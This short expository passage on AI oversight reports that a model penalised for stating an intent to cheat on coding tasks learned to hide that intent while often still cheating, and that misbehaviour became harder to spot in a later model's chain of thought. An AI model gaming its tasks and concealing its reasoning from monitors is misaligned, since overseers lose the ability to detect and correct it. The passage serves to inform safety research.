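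Training can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing. In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to hide the intention and often went on cheating. In September 2026 OpenAI said that misbehaviour had become harder to detect by reading the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra. As written reasoning reveals less, researchers who start with it will more often have to examine the model's activations as well.
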